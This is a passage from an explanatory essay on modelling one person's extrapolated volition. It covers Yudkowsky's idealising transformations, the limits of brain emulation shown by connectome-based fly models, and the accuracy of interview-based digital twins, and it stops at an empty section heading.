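# Modelling a Person's Idealised Preferences with Simulated Minds: Feasibility and Failure Modes

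## What does it mean to extrapolate one person's preferences?

A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if their knowledge, thinking and character were improved in certain ways, rather than what they ask for now. The term comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed in 2004 that a very powerful AI should act on the extrapolated volition of humankind. Yudkowsky pictured starting with individuals by building a model of a person's mind, improving it in the ways that person would wish, and finding out what it then prefers.

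*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with an example of two boxes, A and B. Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he wrongly guesses that it is in box A, so his decision is to ask for box A. Yudkowsky calls what Fred still wants in this case, box B, his "volition", and thinks that someone who knows where the diamond is and gives him box A has not really helped him.

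Yudkowsky lists four ways to describe what went wrong. Fred would be disappointed by box A and happier with box B. He would look back and wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the box with the diamond, and "box A" was only his guess about which one that was. If he had known one simple fact, he would have chosen box B. All four descriptions give the same answer here, but in other cases they can give different answers. Suppose a patient would choose to hear a grim diagnosis and would never regret hearing it, but would be less happy afterwards. A helper should then tell her if the standard is informed choice, but not if it is happiness.

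People often extrapolate each other's preferences in small ways. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator has only lemonade, so you bring lemonade. You take your rough model of the friend's mind, add a fact the friend lacked, and predict what the friend would then choose. This works because learning what is in the refrigerator barely changes the friend.

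Philosophers had defined a person's good in similar terms long before Yudkowsky's proposal. In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick considered the view that a person's future good is what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to him. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, counts Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton among the later supporters of such "full information" accounts. These accounts define a person's good, but Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 point out that Yudkowsky's proposal is a technique for finding it out with reasonable accuracy.

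### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky then considers a much harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and the question for his volition is what the code of a friendly AI should look like. Besides facts, Fred would need years of education, new skills, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Slightly different histories would produce Freds who wrote different code, and today's Fred might not recognise any of those Freds. Even so, today's Fred has some relevant wishes. For example, he would not want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he has no idea what a paperclip is.

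To describe how an extrapolation can go from easy to hopeless, Yudkowsky offers three quantities, and admits that they are ad hoc.

Spread is how unpredictable a volition is. You might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute. Muddle is how much a volition contradicts itself, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person, and how firm the steps leading to it were. Fred's wish for box B is a short-distance volition, since he would agree as soon as someone told him. A medium-distance volition would become obvious to him only after long education and argument. At long distance, the present person would find the result incomprehensible, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from merely finding it outrageous.

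An accurate model of a person can spread its predictions over several answers. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana, the model should give 30% rather than a flat "no". But a bad model can also scatter its answers, and the two cases look alike from the outside. Whoever runs the extrapolation has to work out whether the spread comes from uncertainty in Fred's own preferences or from their ignorance of him.

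High spread or muddle is supposed to stop the process. Yudkowsky wants a young AI in that position to leave the question pending, call a programmer or shut down, and never to guess. Despite the word "coherent" in the title, an extrapolated person need not be coherent, and the AI should act only on the parts that are, as Yudkowsky explains in a remark quoted in LessWrong's wiki entry on the proposal.

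How far an extrapolation may go also depends on who is doing it. Yudkowsky would have a person extrapolate a friend's preferences only as far as the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that, because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of meddling. Yudkowsky holds that different precautions apply to an AI. This presumably depends on the AI being far better at extrapolation than people are, and it still has to be shown that an AI could be.

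### The changes to be made

Yudkowsky's formula, which he calls poetic, describes what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Each clause describes an idealising transformation, which is a change to make to the model of a person before reading off its preferences.

The diamond example illustrates "knew more". Fred believes the diamond is in box A, but if he knew it was in box B, he would predictably ask for box B. Yudkowsky adds an awkward variant in which Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is mistaken, yet would still be indignant on finding box A empty. In this case Fred's volition is muddled, and learning where the diamond is would not be enough to clear it up.

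The example for "thought faster" is a person who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, with no new information, they would see and prefer a simple way that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends the clause to thinking better as well as longer, for instance with more neurons, and notes that distance grows as the result becomes harder for the present person to follow.

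"Were more the people we wished we were" is a different sort of change, because it alters what the person cares about. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and someone must stop him. Fred believes that hatred is never a proper reason to kill. He hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, and his wish to be free of hatred would deepen over the years even after he stopped believing in such beings. But the history of his mind shows that he wants Steve dead because he hates him, and that he added the talk of protecting others later as a rationalisation. When the hatred in the model is reduced, Fred rejects the plan and is horrified by it. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, and classes this as a medium-distance extrapolation.

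The result depends heavily on the choice to turn down Fred's hatred, since removing his scruple about hatred instead would have kept the killing in his extrapolated preferences. Fred's own wish about the sort of person to become determines which change to make, so the model has to contain that wish and get its strength right. Yudkowsky's order of evaluation starts with whether Fred wants this desire included in his volition at all. Where Fred has no settled view about whom to become, the clause can increase spread, since one undecided matter of character may affect a vast number of later choices. The clause can also reduce spread, because someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might, as a nicer person, predictably move to Australia.

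The later Arbital entry restates the scheme for one person as giving them more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. This is tidier, but the difficulty about Fred's hatred remains. The entry concedes that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should govern which others.

A further clause, "had grown up farther together", adds social interaction to the extrapolation. People change their minds when they talk to others, and Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell. So even a model of one person has to include some model of the people they would talk to. He thought social interaction was probably intractable to predict in the real world, but no more so than a single person's volition.

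### From a goal to a procedure

The first question in the paper's Q&A is how an AI would extrapolate someone's preferences, and whether it would do so by extending trends in what people have wanted so far. Yudkowsky answers that he had in mind "a detailed model of each individual mind", with as much detail as the transformations require. The AI would use the model to approximate the result of an imaginary experiment on the real person, such as inserting new knowledge into their mind, having them sit down and think for a year, or seeing what their opinion would be after they had grown up for fifty years. What the person would then think is meant to be a question of fact, about which an AI can gather evidence and be more or less right.

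He did not expect perfection. Quantum randomness alone rules out an exact forecast of a person, and a ban on conscious simulations might limit accuracy further. His main reply to the worry is that the AI would extrapolate a population. It might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would, after extrapolation, agree with some proposition, yet have little idea which side any particular person would take. Very crude models might be good enough for that. This reply doesn't help anyone who wants to know what Fred would want, because errors about individuals can cancel in a total if they don't all lean the same way, but a forecast for one person has no other people's errors to offset its own.

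Yudkowsky warns that the paper states what he wants and "doesn't say how to do it". In an announcement that the Foresight Institute (2004) carried in June, he described the paper, then titled *Collective Volition*, as not technical. He calls the process that turns knowledge of Fred's brain into Fred's volition "something complicated", and he did not think programmers could write it by hand; they would have to teach it to a generally intelligent AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, advises against pursuing this goal with a first advanced AI, partly because even a term like "know more" seems complicated and value-laden.

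Still, the answer about the detailed model implies a procedure in which we gather data on the person, build a model from the data, apply the idealising transformation to the model, and read off the preferences of the result. Each step can introduce its own kind of error.

The data can introduce error by leaving things out. Yudkowsky allows the data to be anything from a complete readout of the brain to an approximate picture of the mind, and the case of Steve shows how much the difference matters. If the record holds only what Fred says, a model that fits it perfectly will be a Fred who wants Steve dead for public-spirited reasons, and it will contain no hatred for the extrapolation to reduce.

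A model of a person can be unfaithful to them. In an extreme example, Yudkowsky imagines a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves, which would not model Fred's volition even if we called it that. Less obvious failures are harder to catch with tests that only check predictions. Suppose two models of Fred both correctly predict that he will ask for box A, but in the first he wants the diamond and thinks it is there, while in the second he simply likes box A. If both are told that the diamond is in box B, only the first changes its request. A model can therefore match everything Fred has done so far for the wrong reasons, and so give the wrong answer once someone alters it.

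An intervention meant to inform or improve the modelled person may instead distort their preferences. Arbital's entry notes that the things that can change a mind might include patterns that in effect hack the brain, so the procedure needs a way to identify arguments that the person would endorse being moved by. That test has to start from the person's present standards, because a wiser Fred can't be consulted about what wisdom is before he has been made wiser. Yudkowsky does allow for doing this in stages, with each slightly wiser Fred helping to define the next and moving further from the original. A simulated year of thought also needs an environment, including books and company, that someone other than Fred will have chosen. The essay *coherent extrapolated dreaming* asks what kind of environment is enough for wisdom to grow in, and argues that Yudkowsky's proposal lacks a theory of what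 in a person can become wise.

Finally, one can misread the result even if the model is flawless. Arbital's example is a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One could serve whatever they pick when all three are on offer, whatever they would enjoy most, or whatever they would ask for after learning that their preferences run in a circle. These may be three different pizzas. Yudkowsky addressed this problem in a June 2004 mailing-list message, *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*. He wrote that people do not act so as to maximise any fixed measure of value, and that one should ask what extrapolated people would decide and infer what they "want" from those decisions. This avoids assuming that Fred has a consistent list of preferences, but it leaves open whether to use the decision he would make after a year of thought or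 the one he would make after fifty years of growing up.

Checking the model against the living person can expose some of these errors. If someone tells the real Fred where the diamond is, his next request shows whether the model predicted him correctly. Nobody can run the same test on a prediction of how Fred would change over fifty years of growing up. Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge", someone who would look at the final outcome and approve or refuse it. But a judge who finds a distant result strange cannot tell from the strangeness alone whether Fred would have changed that much or the model made a mistake along the way.

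## How detailed must the model be, and can a brain be copied in that detail?

Yudkowsky wanted each mind modelled in as much detail as the idealising changes require, which leaves open how much that is. Models of a person work at roughly three levels. A behavioural model predicts the person's likely response to a situation, and its internal parts need not correspond to anything in the person. A psychological model has separate parts for what the person believes, what they want, and how they reason from these to a choice. A mechanistic model reproduces the working parts of the brain, such as its neurons (nerve cells) and the synapses through which they signal to each other. Any beliefs and desires it has come from how those parts interact, as they do in the person.

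Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, draw a related distinction between simulation and emulation, taken from a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at a chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may capture the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. A diary holds far less information than is needed to determine the state of the writer's brain. A digital twin, which works from one person's interviews or survey answers, has the same limitation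 however well it predicts that person's other answers.

### Idealisation is an intervention

An idealising transformation is an intervention on the model. We can't directly predict its outcome from the person's past behaviour, because that behaviour reflects their old beliefs and character.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(eats spinach | believes it healthy) is the share of people with that belief who eat spinach. P(eats spinach | do(believes it healthy)) is the share of people who would eat it if someone gave them the belief and changed nothing else. The first number could be high just because people who like spinach readily believe it is healthy. Someone who hates spinach might then still not eat it after being given the same belief. Extrapolation needs the second number, but data on behaviour gives the first.

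Suppose Ann has refused a certain food 100 times, and two models of her fit every refusal. In the health model, she would enjoy the food but thinks it is unhealthy. In the taste model, she dislikes the taste and doesn't consider her health. To allow for slips, suppose each model gives a 99% chance of refusal on each occasion. Each then gives the whole record a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%. Because these probabilities are equal, Bayes' rule leaves the relative odds of the two models unchanged, and another thousand refusals would not change them either.

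If we add the true belief that the food is healthy, Ann starts eating it in the health model but still refuses it in the taste model. If we are equally confident in the two models, we can only say that there is about a 50% chance she would eat it. In a third model she has both reasons for refusing, and she still refuses because the new belief removes only one of them.

The record lacks variety. If Ann happily eats crisps, which she also thinks are unhealthy, the health model becomes less likely. We could ask her why, although she may be rationalising, as Fred was about Steve. Or we could tell her that the food is healthy and watch what she does. That would be a real intervention, but we couldn't make one like it for Fred's fifty years of growing up.

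A behavioural model also has no belief to change. The most we can do is add "Ann has read that this food is healthy" to its input. It will then predict what Ann does after reading this, which may differ from what she would do if she believed it. A psychological model does have a belief to change, but its builder had to decide whether health or taste explained the refusals. One reason to copy the brain itself is that doing so might settle this without anyone having to guess.

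### The same problem in neurons

Neural activity can have more than one explanation too. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of a circuit that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. The versions differed in the strengths of their synapses and the electrical properties of their cells. Versions with widely different settings produced almost indistinguishable rhythms, a phenomenon neuroscientists call degeneracy. Someone with only a recording of the rhythm could not work out the settings, and two circuits with nearly the same rhythm might respond quite differently to a drug that blocks one type of channel in the cell membrane.

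Larger models have the same weakness. The Blue Brain Project modelled part of a rat's cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, inferring most of the connections from the cells' shapes and positions. The model's activity resembled that of real cortex in several tests. But Zanichelli and colleagues point out that other settings could have produced similar activity, so the resemblance does not show that the model has the right mechanisms or would correctly predict anything new.

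Researchers can test this by intervening on the brain. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compares two kinds of network fitted to recordings from mice. The standard kind has generic units that feed back on each other, while the other has some biology built in, including separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons that fire in spikes. The paper tests how well each predicts the effect of optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off. Some of the biological constraints improved the predictions, both in simulated data and in real mice. This modestly supports the idea that a model with more of the right structure predicts better after an intervention. However, the interventions lasted only moments and involved nothing like a change of mind.

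### Preserving, scanning and tracing a brain

In whole brain emulation, researchers would measure a brain's mechanism instead of inferring it from behaviour. They would preserve the brain, scan it, reconstruct its wiring, assign properties to its cells and synapses, run the result on a computer, and check it against the original. This was largely theory when Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap in 2008. At that time, the only animal with a complete connectome, or map of its neurons and their connections, was the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the rate at which researchers can collect data from living neurons has since grown about a hundredfold.

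Preservation and scanning destroy the brain. Technicians fix it chemically after death, cut it into slices often just tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. Any recordings of its activity must be made beforehand. A copy used for extrapolation would therefore start from the person as they were at death, and nobody could compare its predictions with what the person really does.

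For a human brain, the scans alone would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Finishing them within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel.

Software then traces each neuron through the slices, and people correct its mistakes. This proofreading took 33 person-years for FlyWire, a map of the fruit fly brain. In an earlier phase of that project, it took about 19 minutes per neuron. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, it took experts more than three and a half hours per neuron. At that rate, proofreading the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take roughly 150 million working years. Even for a mouse brain, Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading.

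These figures could soon be out of date, because most of the cost is for work that AI is taking over. The newest automated methods have cut key error rates by a factor of ten or more. Recent work on zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At that rate, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short companion to the report, projects the cost falling towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the total to $86 billion.

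The table gives an idea of the scale. The row for the fly's brain and nerve cord comes from *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026), and the other rows come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Tissue | Neurons | Synapses | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly brain (FlyWire) | about 140,000 | over 50 million | complete and proofread |
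| Fruit fly brain and nerve cord (BANC) | 172,433 | 35.7 million | whole nervous system of one female |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex (MICrONS) | about 120,000 | 523 million | over 1,700 axons proofread by January 2025 |
| Cubic millimetre of human cortex | about 16,000 cells | 150 million | 104 cells proofread at first release |
| Whole human brain | about 86 billion | about 164 trillion in the neocortex alone | none at the level of synapses |

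The two fly totals presumably differ because the projects detected and filtered synapses differently. The mouse sample has slightly fewer neurons than the fly's brain but about ten times as many synapses. A human brain has about 700,000 times as many neurons as the mouse sample.

### What the wiring leaves undetermined

A complete map of Ann's brain would show which neurons connect and by how many synapses, but not what the neurons do with the signals. In *Connectomes*, a review of the field, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) call such maps necessary but not sufficient. The number of synapses between two neurons does not give the strength of their effect on each other. The map records a single moment, so it leaves out how synapses change with experience. It also leaves out how excitable each cell is and the state of the chemicals that adjust whole circuits at once (neuromodulators). Even in *C.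 elegans*, when researchers stimulated neurons one at a time and watched the others, signals often took different routes from those the anatomy suggested.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much this matters. They used pairs of artificial networks. The "teacher" stands for a real brain. The "student" has exactly the same wiring but does not know the teacher's cell properties, namely each neuron's gain (how strongly it responds to input) and its bias (how readily it fires in the first place). In a simple network of this kind, the activity of neuron *i* is

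r_i = g_i · f(Σ_j W_ij r_j + b_i),

where the connectome supplies the connection weights W and someone has to find the gain g and the bias b of every neuron. That leaves two unknowns per neuron, or about 172 billion for a human brain, even if we generously assume that the map gives the weights exactly.

An earlier version of the work, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, reports that the wiring is often not enough to predict neural activity, because networks that share a connectome and perform the same task can still have different internal activity. It also reports that recording from a small subset of the neurons can remove this ambiguity and bring the student's activity into line with the teacher's, and that the theory can identify the most informative neurons to record.

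It is unclear how much this remedy would help in a person. During brain surgery, researchers have recorded up to about 100 human neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible, so anyone copying one would have to infer most cell properties from structure. They suggest developing this method in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying it to larger brains.

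Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network from the measured wiring of 64 cell types and fitted the unknown properties of the cells and synapses by training it to detect visual motion. The activity of its neurons then agreed with measurements from 26 studies. So wiring and a known task can together predict much of a circuit's activity, especially where neurons connect sparsely, as they do in real brains. But the researchers knew what the circuit was for. To fit the circuits behind Ann's preferences in this way, we would have to state what they compute, which is close to what we are using the extrapolation to find out.

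### How well do the copies work so far?

The fly is the most advanced case. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) modelled the whole fly brain with simple units that add up their inputs, gradually leak charge, and fire when they reach a threshold. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, and otherwise relied on the wiring and standard values for the cells. The model correctly predicted 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly about feeding and grooming.

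In October 2026 Minnick and colleagues applied the same parameters to the map of a fly's brain and nerve cord, and put the network in a simulated body. One fixed rule turns smells and approaching objects into the firing of sensory neurons, and another turns the firing of motor neurons into steps. Although nobody had trained the network to navigate, the simulated flies reached 95% of 32 odour sources in nine arenas with walls in the way. When the researchers shuffled the connections, keeping the number and type that each neuron had, the flies reached only 18%, so the measured wiring clearly matters. The flies reached 2% when the team switched off their senses and replayed the original leg commands.

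The team also tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and only seven met every criterion. A signal that should trigger the escape jump failed to get through until the researchers added a connection by hand, because in a living fly it relies on an electrical junction that the map doesn't include. Any smell activated 68% of the model's odour-encoding cells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, until the researchers cut the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its strength.

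In a real fly, activating one of the two steering neurons called DNa02 turns the animal towards that neuron's side. In the model, it increases the drive to the legs on that side, which turns the simulated fly away. So a simulated fly can find nearly every source of odour and still respond to a simple intervention in the opposite way to a real one.

Work on fish and mice is further behind. A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons, and researchers can record activity across roughly 80% of its brain. As of 2025, several teams had scanned whole zebrafish brains but were still proofreading the resulting maps. One project is mapping the wiring of a fish whose activity it had already recorded. Copying a particular person would require data on structure and function from the same individual, and such data are exceptionally rare.

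For the mouse, the strongest results come from copying neural activity without the wiring. Wang and colleagues (2025), as described by Zanichelli and colleagues, trained a deep neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex while mice watched natural films. The network also received the animals' pupil position and running speed. It predicted how individual neurons would respond to films it had never seen, and its artificial neurons developed the same preferences for the orientation and position of shapes as the real ones. Keeping the network's core fixed and adapting only the outer parts to a new mouse gave more accurate predictions than training a separate network for each animal.

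This is prediction beyond the training data, and it may be enough for a new picture. But only what the mouse sees has changed. The core of the network is not a map of the animal's circuits, so it has no particular synapse to strengthen or cell to remove. The tests also don't measure what the neurons would do after the mouse had learned something that changed how it responds. In Ann's example, this is like predicting her reaction to a new dish, which is valuable, but nobody has shown that the network can do the equivalent of predicting her reaction after she herself has changed.

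Neural activity is hard to predict far ahead, even in a worm. One project trained networks on recordings from 284 *C. elegans* and could predict their neural activity for about 20 time steps of 0.7 seconds, or 14 seconds in total. The researchers' scaling estimate is that reaching 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take data from about 8,400 worms. Extrapolated volition may require simulating a year of human thought. The simulation would need to get only the conclusion right, not each neuron's activity, but no one has shown that this is easier.

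Computers can already run networks the size of a human brain. One group simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on a cluster with 14,012 graphics processors. The simulation ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. It was not a copy of any particular person's brain, because the group estimated the connections from brain scans with a resolution of three millimetres. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* identifies the shortage of good experimental data as the main obstacle now, and suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

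Validation may be the hardest step. The field has no agreed standard for judging whether an emulation is faithful. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web version of the report, requires an emulation, at minimum, to cover nearly all neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish types of cell, and run at the speed at which neurons fire. A model could meet all these requirements and still be unfaithful. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that include behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances. For extrapolation, I would put most weight on the responses to disturbances, since the DNa02 example shows that good behaviour is weak evidence of a faithful emulation.

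### What a copied brain would still lack

Suppose all of this succeeds and we have a faithful emulation of Ann. Her belief that the food is unhealthy is in the emulation, but it is unlabelled and spread over the strengths of an unknown number of synapses. We still don't know the answer to our question about health and taste, even though the emulation contains it.

The fly shows what an edit might look like when biologists know which synapses to change. Decades of experiments have shown that certain output synapses of the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, help determine whether a fly approaches or avoids an odour. When Minnick and colleagues weakened those synapses under a rule that imitates the effect of dopamine, the simulated fly turned away from an odour it used to approach. In tests outside the body, the edit also spread to a second odour, which shared three of the first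 one's five input channels and took on 70 to 96% of the same weakening. Real flies also generalise between similar smells, so this is not necessarily a fault. But someone who edits Ann's belief about one food should expect to change her view of others, and would need to know which of those changes she would have made herself.

For "knew more", we could give the emulation the evidence, as we would give it to Ann, and let it change its own mind, so that no one has to find the belief. But a faithful emulation will be as stubborn as Ann, and it may reject a true claim that the procedure was supposed to supply. The method is also little use for a change such as reducing Fred's hatred of Steve, where someone has to either find the hatred or persuade him out of it. And talking to an emulation for a year raises the question of whether it is a person.

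One way to make an emulation "think faster" is to run it on faster hardware. This leaves the order of events inside it unchanged, so it should have the same thoughts in less time, as long as its simulated body and surroundings speed up with it. Conversation with people outside would seem very slow to the emulation. On present hardware, at 65 times slower than real time, a week of thought would take more than a year.

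The other meaning is thinking better, but nobody knows which neurons to add to make Ann a better reasoner without changing what she cares about. It isn't obvious that a brain's reasoning and values can be separated. Even an unimproved emulation has to learn as it thinks, because a year of reflection changes a brain. If its rules for strengthening and pruning synapses are slightly wrong, it could match Ann perfectly on the first day and diverge from her over the year.

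### Could a coarse model be enough?

Much of the missing detail may not matter. If Ann's preferences depended on the exact timing of spikes in her brain, they would change from hour to hour. A preference that lasts for years, through sleep, illness and the death of cells, must depend on something more robust. On this view, leaving out fine detail makes a model less certain but not wrong. It might give a 70% chance that Ann would eat the food where a perfect model would give 95%. This adds to the spread that the procedure already has to handle.

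Yudkowsky wants spread and distance to weaken a recommendation to do something much more than a warning against it, which would make spread less damaging. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He writes that this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. An imprecise model of Ann could therefore still help an AI identify what to avoid.

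The fly results give this view some support. Very simple model neurons were enough to model feeding, grooming and finding odours, and Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that a few recordings could make up for not knowing a great many cell properties. But the behaviour in those experiments was simple, and the same models made systematic errors where an electrical junction was missing or a class of synapses was too strong. Leaving out a hormone, a long-standing mood or chronic pain could likewise push every prediction about a person in the same direction, and the model's uncertainty would not increase to reveal the error.

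A coarse model also shows the right amount of spread only if the people using it keep every explanation that fits. If they keep both the health model and the taste model, they will report a 50% chance that Ann would eat the food. If they keep only the health model, because it is simpler or came first, they will report near certainty and may be wrong.

The contrary view therefore seems right that the model need not include neurons, but it seems to underestimate how accurately the model must capture a person's reasons. To predict what Ann would do with the true belief, we need to know whether she refuses because of health or taste. A psychological model that gets this right would be more useful than an emulation that nobody knows how to edit. We may be able to learn her reason without a brain scan, and a good start would be to offer her something that tastes the same and that she already believes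 is healthy.

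## How well can AI predict a particular person from their words and answers?

A language model can answer questions as Ann without a scan of her brain, if it has enough of her own words. Such a digital twin models only her behaviour, but researchers have compared twins with thousands of living people, which nobody can yet do with brain emulations. Twins therefore give the best available evidence of how closely a simulated mind can match a particular person before anyone idealises it.

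### Building and scoring a twin

The usual method is prompting. Researchers put what they have from Ann, such as an interview transcript, into the model's input and ask it to answer a new question as she would. The model is the same for everyone, and only the added text makes it Ann's twin rather than Fred's. The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on many people's transcripts and answers so that it learns how the two are related. The fine-tuned model still needs Ann's transcript to answer as she would.

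In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues built twins of 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, following a script that ranged from their life story to their views on current issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, filled in a personality questionnaire, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. For a 2026 revision, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the transcripts, the survey answers or both, leaving out the answers it had to predict. They also fine-tuned a smaller open model and tested it on people outside its training data.

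The other main source is Twin-2K-500, a public, survey-only dataset from Olivier Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University. Each of 2,058 people answered 500 questions on topics such as personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Researchers hold back 88 of those questions to test the digital twins (*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, 2026).

A twin's score depends on the measure. The strictest measure is how often the twin picks exactly the person's answer. Other measures give partial credit for near misses. If Ann answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six, so it scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. A correlation across people shows whether people who gave higher answers to a question have twins who also gave higher answers.

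Two sets of digital twins can be equally close to people's real answers but differ in how well they rank those people, as *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) shows with an example like this one. Ann rates her feeling of lacking control at 2 out of 7, and Fred rates his at 4. If both twins answer 3, each is one point off. If Ann's twin answers 3 and Fred's answers 5, each is still one point off, but the twins correctly place Fred above Ann.

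### What 85% accuracy meant

The 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study became known for finding that interview twins matched people's GSS answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later (Stanford HAI, *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*). The 85% is a ratio, not the share of answers the twins got right. The 2026 version supersedes the 2024 one, with a newer model and more comparisons. The first column of figures in the table comes from the 2026 version, and the other two are calculated from it.

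| Method | GSS answers matched | Divided by retest agreement | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin from interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and surveys | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

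People repeated their own answers only 79.5% of the time, so it would be unfair to expect a twin to match all of them. Dividing by 79.5 allows for that, but it also rewards the twin for answers anyone could guess. Someone who knew nothing about Ann and always gave the sample's commonest answer would be right 59.3% of the time, which is already 75% of the benchmark. It is more informative to ask how much of the distance between those two figures the twin covers:

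(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 / 20.2 ≈ 0.67.

By this measure, the combined twin closes about two thirds of the gap, and a twin with only demographic data closes almost none.

Test-retest agreement isn't a strict ceiling on a twin's accuracy either. Suppose Ann has an 80% chance of saying yes each time someone asks whether she trusts the press. Two of her answers will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a twin that always says yes will match her 80% of the time. The twin agrees with Ann more often than she agrees with herself because it leaves out her wavering, which is part of the spread that Yudkowsky wanted an extrapolation to report.

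Two thirds of the gap is still a good result, and it does reflect the individual. The combined twins agreed with their own person on 73% of answers and with a twin given no personal information on 64%. Twins given only demographics agreed with their own person on 61% and with the twin given no personal information on 75%.

The twins' method is less impressive than their accuracy. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contain direct answers to about one in ten of the scored questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Decision trees, a standard statistical method with no language model, reached 72.6% accuracy using demographics and other survey answers, though they had the advantage of training on other people's answers to the same question. When the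 researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the twins' accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

Interviews and surveys also improved predictions of personality, but not of behaviour in the economic games, where people decide things like how much money to share with a stranger or contribute to a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined twins were off by 0.29 on average. Twins with only demographics were off by 0.27, and predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but only by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone.

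Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values translate into choices when money or reputation is at stake. This would be a problem in a case like Fred's, since his stated reasons for killing Steve leave out the hatred behind them.

The study warrants some caution. Three of its authors have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations, although they collected the data before founding it. The interviews are private, so other researchers can't rebuild the interview twins and check them.

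### A test with new questions

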